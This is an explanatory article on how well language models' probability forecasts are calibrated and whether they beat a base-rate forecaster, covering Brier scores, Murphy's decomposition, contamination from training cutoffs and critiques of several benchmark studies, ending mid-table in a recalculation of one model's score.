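# How well calibrated language models' probability forecasts are, and whether they beat the base rate

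## How probability forecasts are scored, and what the base-rate forecaster tests

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. A user can ask it for the probability that a central bank will cut interest rates by March, then compare the answer with what happened. Researchers have put many thousands of such questions to models, most of them from prediction markets (exchanges where people bet on events) and forecasting websites. They want to know whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and whether a model gives higher probabilities to the events that do happen or only reflects roughly how often such events happen overall. Published answers conflict, partly because studies use different measures, and the same forecasts can score well on one and badly on another.

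Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked a model whether the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, would stand above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. The model was one of four from that year: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had the date of the question, 11 June, but no news and no prices, so it worked through cases. If the index started at 5,800, it put the chance at about 10%. From 5,900 to 5,980 the chance was 25% to 40%, and from 6,000 upwards 50% to 65%. It returned 0.34. The index fell short and the question resolved to no. (Forecasters say that a question "resolves" when its outcome becomes official.)

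That outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. Someone who gives a probability of 0.34 expects a no about two times in three, and a yes would not have proved them wrong. Judging the probabilities requires a large batch of forecasts.

### The Brier score

The usual score for such a batch comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the difference between each forecast and its outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and averaging over all the questions:

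Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. The share-index question contributes 0.34², or 0.116. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, and a forecast of 1 for something that does not happen scores the maximum, 1. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. Studies of yes-or-no questions now generally use half that sum.

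To score a forecast correctly, the scorer must know which event the probability refers to. The transcript of the share-index forecast ends with the answer "no" and a confidence of 0.66, which is equivalent to a 0.34 chance of a yes. Scoring the 0.66 as the chance of a yes raises the squared error from 0.116 to 0.436. This mistake is easy to make, and Karkar and Chopra's own summary of the case attaches the 0.34 to the answer "no".

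Counting correct answers is simpler than scoring probabilities, but it discards most of the information in a forecast. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives the example of two models that assign probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 to the same event. Both predict a yes, so a count of correct answers gives them the same score. Their Brier scores are 0.2025 and 0.0025 if the event happens, and 0.3025 and 0.9025 if it does not.

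There is also a reason for the squaring. Suppose an event has a true probability q and a forecaster gives p. The expected score then works out as

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first part. The second part is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest best estimate. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Brier warned against forecasting only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

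### The base-rate forecaster and the skill score

A Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A base-rate forecaster answers every question with the base rate, the share of questions in the set that turn out yes. If the base rate is b, this forecaster scores (1 − b)² on a share b of the questions and b² on the rest, for an average of b(1 − b). That average is 0.25 when half the questions turn out yes and 0.0475 when one in twenty does, even though the forecaster knows nothing about the individual questions.

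Raw Brier scores are not comparable across sets with different base rates. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study that forecasts the use of new words, the score (lower is better) rose from 0.067 to 0.115 between two experiments, but the base rates differed, so the raw change overstated how much calibration had worsened.

Average scores can also mislead when a set mixes questions with different base rates. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but gives the base rate on the 50% questions has an average Brier score of about 0.125. One who gives the base rate on the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions averages about 0.1, and looks better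 because lower scores are better.

The Brier skill score puts the comparison with the base rate into one number:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ base-rate forecaster's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 1 and the base-rate forecaster scores 0. A negative score means the model did worse than the base-rate forecaster, which ignores the content of the questions.

The base-rate forecaster has one unfair advantage, which Brier noted. In his example it rained on three days out of ten, so the best constant forecast was 0.3, but nobody could have known that beforehand. A forecaster who used a long-run rate of 0.2 would have scored slightly worse (0.22 against 0.21 on today's scale). Most studies of language models use the rate observed in the test set, though they could compare against other simple forecasters instead.

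### A hundred questions

If 20 of 100 questions turn out yes, the base-rate forecaster gives each question a 20% probability and scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

A model gives a probability of 50% to each of 50 questions and 30% to each of another 50. In the first group 18 of the events happen, a rate of 36%, and in the second only 2 do, a rate of 4%. The model can distinguish more likely events from less likely ones, since events in the first group happen nine times as often, but its forecasts are too high in both groups.

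The model scores 0.25 on each question in the first half. In the second half, it scores 0.49 on each of the two events that happen and 0.09 on each of the 48 that do not, an average of 0.106. Its score over the whole set is 0.178, which is worse than the base-rate forecaster's 0.16, so its skill score is −0.11.

A calibration curve shows which forecasts are too high or too low. Each point represents a group of similar forecasts, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of yes on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated forecaster's points fall on the diagonal. This model's points, (50%, 36%) and (30%, 4%), are both well below it, so the stated probabilities are too high. The base-rate forecaster has a single point, (20%, 20%), which is on the diagonal.

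Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve as the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighting each group by its number of forecasts. Here the two halves are equal in size and their gaps are 14 and 26 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.20, compared with zero for the base-rate forecaster.

AUC measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, which neither the curve nor the ECE measures. AUC stands for "area under the curve" (a different curve, which plots hits against false alarms). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The model ranks 864 correctly and 64 the wrong way round, and ties on 672, so its AUC is 0.75. The base-rate forecaster ties on all 1,600 and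 gets 0.5, which means it has no ability to rank. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

AUC doesn't measure calibration, so two formulas with nearly the same AUC can lead to different decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two formulas that British doctors can use to predict heart disease. Their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the usual 20% risk threshold for treatment, the first identified 110 of every 1,000 men and the second identified 206.

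### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score contains both kinds of information and that they come apart exactly:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Computing the terms starts with grouping the questions that received the same probability and finding the share of yes in each group. The reliability term is the average squared distance between the stated probability and that share. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The resolution term is the average squared distance between each group's share of yes and the base rate. It grows as the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. It depends only on the questions and equals the base-rate forecaster's score.

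"Resolution" here means something like the resolution of a photograph, the ability to make out separate things. It is unrelated to a question resolving.

For the model in the example:

- Reliability is the average of (0.50 − 0.36)² = 0.0196 and (0.30 − 0.04)² = 0.0676, which is 0.0436.
- Resolution is the average of (0.36 − 0.20)² and (0.04 − 0.20)². Both are 0.0256, and so is the average.
- Uncertainty is 0.16.

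The sum, 0.0436 − 0.0256 + 0.16, is again 0.178. The model does worse than the base rate because miscalibration adds 0.0436 to its score, while sorting the questions subtracts only 0.0256.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers a more intuitive reading of the reliability and resolution terms. If we replace each of the model's probabilities with how often the event happened when the model gave that probability, 50% becomes 36%, 30% becomes 4%, and the score becomes 0.1344. The reliability term is how much this correction improves the model's score (0.178 − 0.1344 = 0.0436), and the resolution term is how far the corrected forecasts beat the base rate (0.16 − 0.1344 = 0.0256).

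| Forecaster | Gives first half | Gives second half | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model as stated | 50% | 30% | 0.0436 | 0.0256 | 0.178 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Model after correction | 36% | 4% | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.1344 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.75 |

The correction in the last row uses hindsight. In practice a researcher has to fit the correction on earlier questions, for instance by Platt scaling, and hope that it carries over to new ones.

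Li and colleagues report the same breakdown for a real model, Claude Opus (they tested versions 4.1 and 4.6), on Polymarket questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward. Reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, for a score of 0.193. Miscalibration cancelled about a third of the improvement that came from distinguishing likelier events from less likely ones.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, so a forecaster who gives 0 to everything that happens and 1 to everything that does not has the highest possible resolution, along with the worst possible reliability term. AUC does account for direction, and this forecaster's AUC is zero. When a model uses many different probabilities, researchers have to group them into bins, and the three terms may then no longer add up exactly to the score.

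Small samples also inflate the resolution term. If the 20 yes outcomes were scattered at random over 100 questions in ten groups, the groups would differ by luck, and resolution would average about 0.015. With two groups the average would be only 0.0016, so the 0.0256 in the example is far more than luck would normally produce. Resolution above zero is therefore weak evidence on its own, particularly with many groups and few questions.

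### What beating the base rate shows, and what losing to it leaves open

If a model's forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes, each group of forecasts will, apart from luck, contain the same share of yes outcomes as the whole set, and resolution will be zero. The model's expected score will be the base-rate forecaster's score plus a penalty for every departure from the base rate, so it can at best match that forecaster, by giving the base rate every time. If a model beats the base-rate forecaster by more than sampling error could explain, its forecasts must contain some information about individual questions. That information may be crude. For example, a model could beat the base-rate forecaster just by giving lower probabilities to one category of event that seldom happens.

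A model can lose to the base rate even when its forecasts help distinguish events that happen from those that don't. The model in the example has a skill score of −0.11, but its resolution is 0.0256 and its AUC is 0.75. A reader who saw only the skill score might wrongly conclude that its forecasts carried no information.

Good calibration proves just as little, because the base-rate forecaster in the table has no calibration error but can't help anyone decide which of the 100 events to prepare for. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 100 questions, one for each cardinal who might become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because 20% of the 10% forecasts came true. But the Brier score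 improves from 0.0099 to 0.0085, and the forecast is more useful because it identifies the cardinals most likely to win.

The margin needed to exceed sampling error depends on the number of questions. In the example, the model's deficit of 0.018 has a standard error of about 0.02 if the questions are treated as independent, so a second set of 100 questions could easily put the model ahead. Even the corrected forecasts' advantage of 0.0256 over the base rate is only a little more than two standard errors. Li and colleagues, who have about 1,500 questions for most models, estimate sampling error by resampling. They draw questions at random with replacement, recompute the Brier score, and repeat this 10,000 times. They count a model as beating the base rate only if its score is lower than the base-rate forecaster's and the middle 95% of its resampled scores excludes the base-rate forecaster's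 score.

### Underconfidence and overconfidence

A forecaster is underconfident when its probabilities are too close to 50%. For example, events given a 70% chance happen 90% of the time, and events given a 30% chance happen 10% of the time. A forecaster is overconfident when its probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%. For example, events given a 90% chance happen 70% of the time, and events given a 10% chance happen 30% of the time.

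Statisticians often use the calibration slope to measure whether probabilities are too extreme or too moderate. They convert the stated probabilities to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) and fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcomes from them. A slope of 1 means the spread of the probabilities is about right. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), on Italian football, found a slope of 1.103 for betting-market forecasts of home wins and interpreted it as mild underconfidence. The statistical model it tested had a slope of 0.995, very close to 1, but the market still forecast better because its probabilities were sharper.

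Van Calster and colleagues distinguish these two from another fault, giving probabilities that are generally too high or generally too low. Brier's paper has an early example with 85 rain forecasts. It rained half the time after forecasts of 80% to 100%, 29% of the time after forecasts of 40% to 59%, and 7% of the time after forecasts of 0% to 19%. The forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones but mostly expected too much rain. Brier advised adjusting the scale.

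The model in the 100-question example is underconfident, because its forecasts of 50% and 30% are closer to 50% than the true rates of 36% and 4%. It also overestimates, with an average forecast of 40% when 20% of the events happen. Its skill score is negative even though it is underconfident, so a negative skill score doesn't prove overconfidence.

Overconfidence can make a forecaster lose to the base rate. In any group of questions that get the same probability, the forecast beats the base rate if it is closer to the group's actual frequency. A forecaster who errs only by staying too close to the base rate therefore never loses to it, but overshooting on a few forecasts can be enough to lose. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an example with six equally common types of event, whose true probabilities run from 5% to 55% in steps of ten points. The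 forecaster gives the exact probability for five of the six types but gives 100% to the events that have a 55% chance. Reliability (0.034) then exceeds resolution (0.029), so the forecaster loses to someone who always gives 30%.

Many studies of language models, including *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), use "overconfident" in another sense, comparing a model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is correct. The two senses often agree, but measuring confidence only in the favoured answer can hide a tendency to overestimate the probability of "yes". Suppose half of a model's forecasts are 60%, for events that happen 50% of the time, and the other half are 40%, for events that happen 30% of the time. Every probability is ten points too high, so the ECE for event probabilities is 0.10. Measured the other way, the model is 60% confident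 in every answer. Its "yes" answers are right 50% of the time and its "no" answers 70% of the time, so it is right 60% of the time overall and the ECE is zero.

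## The view that models barely improve on the base rate

On one view, language models relying only on their training forecast slightly better than the base rate, even if they are newer or larger. The best support is the Resolved Market Forecasting study, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026. They drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 that had settled on the prediction market Polymarket between 2021 and 2026. The questions covered crypto, sports, weather, politics and five other categories.

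Six models answered them. Four were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, all of which Li and colleagues date to the second half of 2025. The other two were open-weight models (anyone can download and run them) from Alibaba's 2024 Qwen2.5 series, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model received only the wording of the question, with no search tool, news or market price.

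Li and colleagues sorted the questions by settlement date. About half had settled by the end of 2024 and half on or after 30 June 2025, and they left out the months between. They meant the later half to test forecasting rather than memory, and it produced these scores:

| Forecaster | Questions | Brier score (95% interval) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,502 | 0.183 (0.173 to 0.193) | 15% |
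| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,502 | 0.186 (0.176 to 0.196) | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,152 | 0.189 (0.178 to 0.201) | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,501 | 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203) | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,502 | 0.210 (0.200 to 0.220) | 3% |
| Base rate | 1,502 | 0.216 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,502 | 0.234 (0.222 to 0.246) | −8% |

All four Claude models beat the base-rate forecaster by more than sampling error would explain. Qwen2.5-32B was indistinguishable from it, and Qwen2.5-7B did worse. (Sonnet 4.6 has fewer questions because about 23% of its replies contained no probability that the researchers' program could read. The base-rate score on the questions it did answer was 0.217.)

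Li and colleagues conclude that the Claude models "barely" beat the base rate.

### Miscalibration and weak separation

In the Murphy decomposition given earlier, miscalibration (the reliability term) accounts for 0.012 of Opus's score of 0.193 in the later period. The other 0.181 is the uncertainty term (0.215) minus the resolution term (0.034), and it reflects how weakly the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't. The study doesn't identify the version of Opus.

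A perfect forecaster scores zero, and miscalibration accounts for only 0.012, or about 6%, of the model's 0.193 shortfall. The other 0.181 (uncertainty minus resolution) arises because the model gave similar probabilities to events that happened and events that didn't. Perfect recalibration would raise the skill score only from 10% to 16%. In the earlier period, miscalibration made up about 11% of the shortfall.

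Still, a resolution of 0.034 reflects real information. A forecaster would get the same figure by sorting the questions into two halves with yes rates of 50% and 13%. Sorting them this well from their wording alone is useful, though it leaves much unexplained within each half.

Li and colleagues don't break down the Qwen scores, but the difference between a model's score and the base rate's equals its reliability term minus its resolution term. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.018 worse than the base rate, so its reliability term must be 0.018 larger than its resolution term. Miscalibration therefore accounts for at least 0.018 of its 0.234 score, and recalibration alone would bring it at least level with the base rate. Qwen2.5-32B's resolution term was 0.006 larger than its reliability term.

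Some of the 0.181 is due to chance that nobody could have foreseen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison with market prices or expert forecasters, so their results don't show how much of it a better forecaster could have removed. The Claude models would have covered more than half the distance from the base rate's score to that of the best available forecasts if those forecasts had scored 0.17 on these questions, but less than a fifth if they had scored 0.05.

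The paper also notes that the models were tested without retrieval. A model that hasn't seen this week's share prices can do little with a question about next week's, however well it reasons, and much of the weak separation may be due to missing information of this kind. (Systems with search are covered under a different view.) The paper doesn't distinguish questions that settled weeks after a model's training cutoff from those that settled many months after it.

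### Newer models, categories and shared errors

If forecasting improved with general ability, the newer Claude models should have scored better than the older ones. Li and colleagues compared models in pairs, using only questions both had answered, so that neither had an easier set.

Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.004 worse than Sonnet 4.5, with an interval from 0.004 better to 0.011 worse. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, and that interval, 0.001 to 0.017 worse, excludes zero. Opus cost five times as much as Sonnet but had no measurable advantage over it in either generation. The only upgrade that helped was from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one, which improved the score by 0.024.

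The evidence for a decline from Opus 4.1 to 4.6 is weak. The interval only just excludes zero, and with four Claude comparisons there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one interval would exclude zero by luck. The evidence that the models did not improve is stronger. In three of the four comparisons, the interval rules out a gain of more than 0.005, or a little over two percentage points of skill. But the study lists all four models as released between August and December 2025, which is a short period for measuring progress.

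Scores varied much more between categories than between Claude models. Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on the same geopolitics questions and 0.205 on sports. Li and colleagues conclude that the type of event matters far more than the choice of model.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Only 34 questions were about geopolitics, and half of the later sample, 745 questions, was categorized as "other". The study also doesn't report each category's base rate, and if those rates differ, the raw scores aren't comparable across categories. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which did worse than the base rate overall, scored 0.149 on geopolitics.

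Li and colleagues also measured whether models made their largest errors on the same questions. The correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.42 in the earlier period and 0.62 in the later one. Among the four Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75, and between Claude and Qwen models from 0.32 to 0.53. Li and colleagues attribute this to models all giving cautious forecasts near the base rate when events are unfamiliar.

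Models that fall back on the base rate would make similar errors. Two forecasters who say 30% every time both have a squared error of 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly. But models that had learned the same facts from similar training text would also tend to be wrong on the same questions, so we can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right.

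### Outcomes the models may have seen

Li and colleagues meant the later period to fall after every Claude model's training cutoff, but they based its start date, 30 June 2025, on the earliest of the four cutoffs instead of the latest. They list the cutoffs as March 2025 for Opus 4.1, July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.1 is therefore the only Claude model for which all the events in the period clearly came after the cutoff.

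The overlap is only about 8 questions for Sonnet 4.5 and 51 of 1,501 for Opus 4.6, but about 488 of 1,152 (42%) for Sonnet 4.6.

Even that last figure depends on what "cutoff" means. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6, five months earlier than the date Li and colleagues used. Anthropic's *Models overview* suggests a reason, since it lists one date for the end of a model's training data and another, often earlier, for the end of its most extensive and reliable knowledge. For Sonnet 4.5, those dates are July and January 2025. A later version of *Models overview* has a column listing January 2026 and August 2025, the same two dates given for Sonnet 4.6. If that column describes Sonnet 4.6, the model probably saw some news from the autumn of 2025, but less than from earlier months.

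Exposure to outcomes should make a model look better at forecasting than it is, so correcting for it should shrink the margins over the base rate and strengthen the view that models barely beat it. The correction can't be large for Opus 4.6. Even if it had remembered all 51 exposed outcomes perfectly, it would score about 0.199 on the remaining questions, still better than the base rate's 0.216. But Sonnet 4.6's entire lead could come from exposure. If it scored 0.151 on its 488 exposed questions, it would only match the base rate on the other 664.

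Models can reach scores like that when prompted to recall the events. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024 and told them to use any genuine memory of the event. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.139 and the newer Opus 4.7 about 0.103.

But Li and colleagues gave no such instruction, and their models don't seem to have recalled much. In the earlier period, whose pre-2025 outcomes should have been in the Claude models' training data, those models scored between 0.196 and 0.220, worse than in the later period. The earlier questions were somewhat harder for a base-rate forecaster (0.233 against 0.215), but that explains only part of the difference. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.220 in the earlier period, much worse than its 0.139 on Bhaskara and colleagues' questions, although the question sets differ, so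 the raw scores aren't directly comparable.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found evidence that models' ordinary forecasts do draw on remembered outcomes. Douven tested 15 models without search on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Sonnet 4.6 picked the right side on 70% of the questions that settled before August 2025, which Douven took as its cutoff, and on 44% of those that settled later. For Opus 4.6 the figures were 65% and 50%. All eleven models with questions on both sides of their cutoffs did better on the older ones.

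Douven kept only questions with at least 75 traders. These may concern better-known events, which models may recall more easily. Li and colleagues found a hint of this effect when they divided their questions by trading volume. In the earlier period, the Claude models did slightly better on the most traded third than on the least traded third, and in the later period they did slightly worse. But Qwen2.5-32B shows the same reversal, and Li and colleagues place both periods after its October 2023 cutoff. If they are right, memory can't fully explain the reversal.

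Opus 4.1 gives the cleanest estimate because it had no overlap. It also had the best score, and its 15% is hard to attribute to memory. Sonnet 4.6 might have seen the outcomes of about 480 questions when Sonnet 4.5 could not have, which makes its failure to beat the older model more striking.

### Other questions and later models

The 11% to 15% margin doesn't hold in every study. In Douven's main set, 107 of the 208 questions resolved yes, so the base-rate forecaster scores 0.25. None of the 15 models beat that. Sonnet 4.6 came closest at 0.273, followed by Opus 4.6 at 0.284, or skill scores of about −9% and −14%. Both models had positive skill scores in the Resolved Market Forecasting study. Memory can't explain the reversal, because most of Douven's questions resolved before the cutoffs he lists for the two models, so exposure to the outcomes should have helped them.

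Without search, later models have done about as well as the Claude models of 2025. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, of which 62% resolved yes. Forecasting that base rate for every question gives a Brier score of 0.236. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.202 and GPT-6 Astra 0.209, for skill scores of 14% and 11%. These Brier scores are converted from the rescaled version the paper reports. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a skill score of 9%, Kimi K3 matched the base rate, and the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did about 5% worse than it.

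The questions are different and possibly harder, so this result doesn't show that a year passed without progress. For economic statistics, Wang and colleagues asked whether the next figure would exceed the last published one. For share prices, they used the closing price on the day before the forecast date as the threshold. A model without recent news has very little information for predicting which side of such a threshold the result will fall on. With 287 questions, a gap of a few percentage points between two models could also be due to chance.

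An earlier set from the same team looks more like the one Li and colleagues used. It had 300 Polymarket questions posed in March 2026, with a yes rate of 22% and a base-rate score of about 0.173. Three models answered without search. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.150, GLM 5.3 scored 0.157 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.167, which are skill scores of about 14%, 10% and 3%. In several sets of questions, the better models have now beaten the base rate by a modest margin and smaller ones have barely beaten it, although Douven's results show that the margin can disappear.

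### GPT-4 in 2023

The view is older than any of these models. For *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a three-month tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. It answered 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India would land a rover on the moon and whether the Black Sea grain deal would resume. GPT-4 had no search tool, but it received the website's background notes and, for some questions, the human participants' median forecast.

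GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20, while the human median was 0.07. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The gap between GPT-4 and that baseline was not statistically significant (p = 0.23, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time). Schoenegger and Park concluded that GPT-4 had not outperformed a forecaster with no information.

That conclusion is too strong for 23 questions. The spread of GPT-4's scores implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.28, so GPT-4 could be much better than the constant forecast or modestly worse. A score of 0.20 against 0.25 would be a skill score of 20%, a bigger margin than any Claude model has in the Resolved Market Forecasting study, where 1,500 questions were enough to establish a smaller one. The constant 50% is also easier to beat than the base rate whenever yes and no outcomes are unevenly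 split.

The evidence that people forecast better than GPT-4 is much stronger. The median human forecast was on the correct side of 50% for 22 of the 23 questions, compared with 16 for GPT-4, and the difference in Brier scores was statistically significant despite the small sample.

Soon afterwards the blogger dynomight (2023), in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, gave GPT-4 the text of 5,000 Manifold questions. One reader estimated from the graphs that its average score was barely below 0.25. Many of the questions were unsuitable, however. One asked whether its author would reach a New York airport by 2 p.m., and others had titles like "test question". GPT-4 often answered 0.5, which is reasonable for questions like the one about the airport.

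### A regression that beat two models on armed conflict

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, July 2026) seems to support a stronger version of the sceptical view, since a very simple statistical model did better than two language models. The task was to predict whether deaths from armed conflict in a country would rise more than 30% above their recent level during a 30-day period. Deaths rose that much in 132 (20%) of the 660 test cases, which came from 22 countries.

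Nemkova compared how well GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024, and a logistic regression predicted escalations. The measure was F1 (higher is better), which combines the share of predicted escalations that happened with the share of actual escalations that the forecaster predicted. The regression scored 0.402, Llama 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333, which is also the score for predicting an escalation every time.

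The language models' answers depended more on the country than on the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage relative to their level of violence, including Myanmar, Yemen and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed the five escalations that occurred there.

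The models had less information than the regression, contrary to Nemkova's argument that they had all of it and failed to use it. The regression used eleven features of recent events, including the number of deaths, the number of violent incidents, and whether deaths in the past two weeks exceeded those in the two weeks before. The models got only the name of the country and the dates. A person with only that information would also have little choice but to give much the same answer for Yemen every month.

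In a second test, the models also received counts of violent events for three earlier months, and both scored lower, with Llama at 0.252 and GPT-4o at 0.168. This is stronger evidence against them, because the extra information made their answers worse. But the comparison with the regression was still unequal, because the counts left out deaths, which the question was about, and stopped before the recent weeks that the regression used.

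F1 is also a poor guide to whether a model beats the base rate. It scores yes-or-no predictions, so Nemkova collected no probabilities. A base-rate forecaster would give escalation a 20% chance in every case and, if forced to choose, would always say no. Its F1 would be zero, the lowest possible, although its 20% forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.16.

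## The view that models are overconfident and do worse than the base rate

A harsher view is that models are so overconfident that they would score better by forecasting the base rate for every question. The main evidence for this view is KalshiBench, a test Nel published in December 2025. Several studies show that models are overconfident, but KalshiBench's most striking evidence that they do far worse than the base rate probably comes from a scoring mistake.

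### The KalshiBench results

Nel drew 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated prediction market in the United States. The questions closed in October and November 2025, after the training cutoffs Nel lists for all five models. Nearly half were about sports or politics. Of the 300, 121 (40%) resolved yes, so the base-rate forecaster scores 0.241.

Each model received the question and its resolution criteria, with instructions to act as an expert forecaster, write out its reasoning, answer yes or no, and then give a number from 0 to 100 for "your confidence that the answer is 'yes'". The last line of the prompt was an instruction to be calibrated, meaning that if the model was 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time on similar questions.

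| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Brier score | Skill score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.227 | 0.057 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.339 | −0.407 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.346 | −0.437 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.347 | −0.446 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.433 | −0.799 | 0.395 |

Only Claude beat the base rate. Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident and that the other four did worse than uninformed guessing.

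Nel also concluded that extended reasoning harms calibration. GPT-5.2-XHigh, a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length before answering, had the worst score, although it wrote about 2 million tokens (word fragments) compared with Claude's 138,000. Nel suggested that long reasoning might produce more arguments for the model's first guess, which would raise its confidence without making it right more often.

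### Numbers that don't match the answers

One model picked the right side 65% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.433, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

The paper's tables suggest that GPT-5.2 did not follow the prompt, which asked for the chance of a "yes". It answered "no" to 231 questions but gave a number below 50 only once. If its numbers were chances of a "yes", it rated "yes" at least as likely as "no" on at least 230 of the questions it answered "no".

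The "accuracy" column in the reliability table, which groups forecasts by stated probability, conflicts with the error rates in another table. The column gives 33.7% for GPT-5.2's 104 forecasts of 90% or more. The other table gives an error rate of only 27.7% for GPT-5.2's answers with more than 90% confidence, which means about 72% were right. The conflict is larger for DeepSeek, with 30.8% "accuracy" in the top group and an error rate of 14.7%.

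The conflict disappears if the "accuracy" column shows the share of questions that resolved yes. Multiplying GPT-5.2's figure for each group by the number of forecasts in it gives 18, 24, 20, 24, 35 and 0, which add up to 121. That matches the number of yes outcomes, whereas GPT-5.2 gave 196 correct answers.

The likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 stated its confidence in its own answer, but Nel's program scored the number as the chance of a yes, the same mistake described earlier with the share-index forecast. A correct "no" with a confidence of 95 would then get a squared error of 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the last line of the prompt describes confidence as how often the model is correct.

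The error rates also fit this explanation. Events that GPT-5.2 rated above 90% happened less often than events it rated between 50% and 60%, so its numbers are almost useless as chances of a yes. But its answers were right more often when the numbers were higher, as we would expect if the numbers were its confidence in those answers.

### GPT-5.2's score recalculated

The published tables are enough to estimate GPT-5.2's score on the second reading, though the estimate is not Nel's. If a model has confidence c in its answer, the squared error is (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong. This gives the same result as converting the confidence in each "no" into a probability of yes and using the ordinary Brier formula.

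The number of wrong answers at each level of confidence comes from the error rates:

- Above 90%, 27.7% of 104 answers were wrong, or about 29.
- Above 80%, 28.3% of 166 were wrong, or about 47, which puts 18 between 80% and 90%.
- Above 70%, 30.3% of 207 were wrong, or about 63, which puts 16 between 70% and 80%.
- GPT-5.2 gave 104 wrong answers in all, which leaves 41 between 50% and 70%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Wrong answers | Sum of squared errors |
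|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 100% | 104 | 95.9% | 29 | 26.8 |
| 80% to 90% | 62 | 83.5% | 18 | 13.7 |
| 70% to 80% | 41 | 75.1% | 16 | 10.6 |
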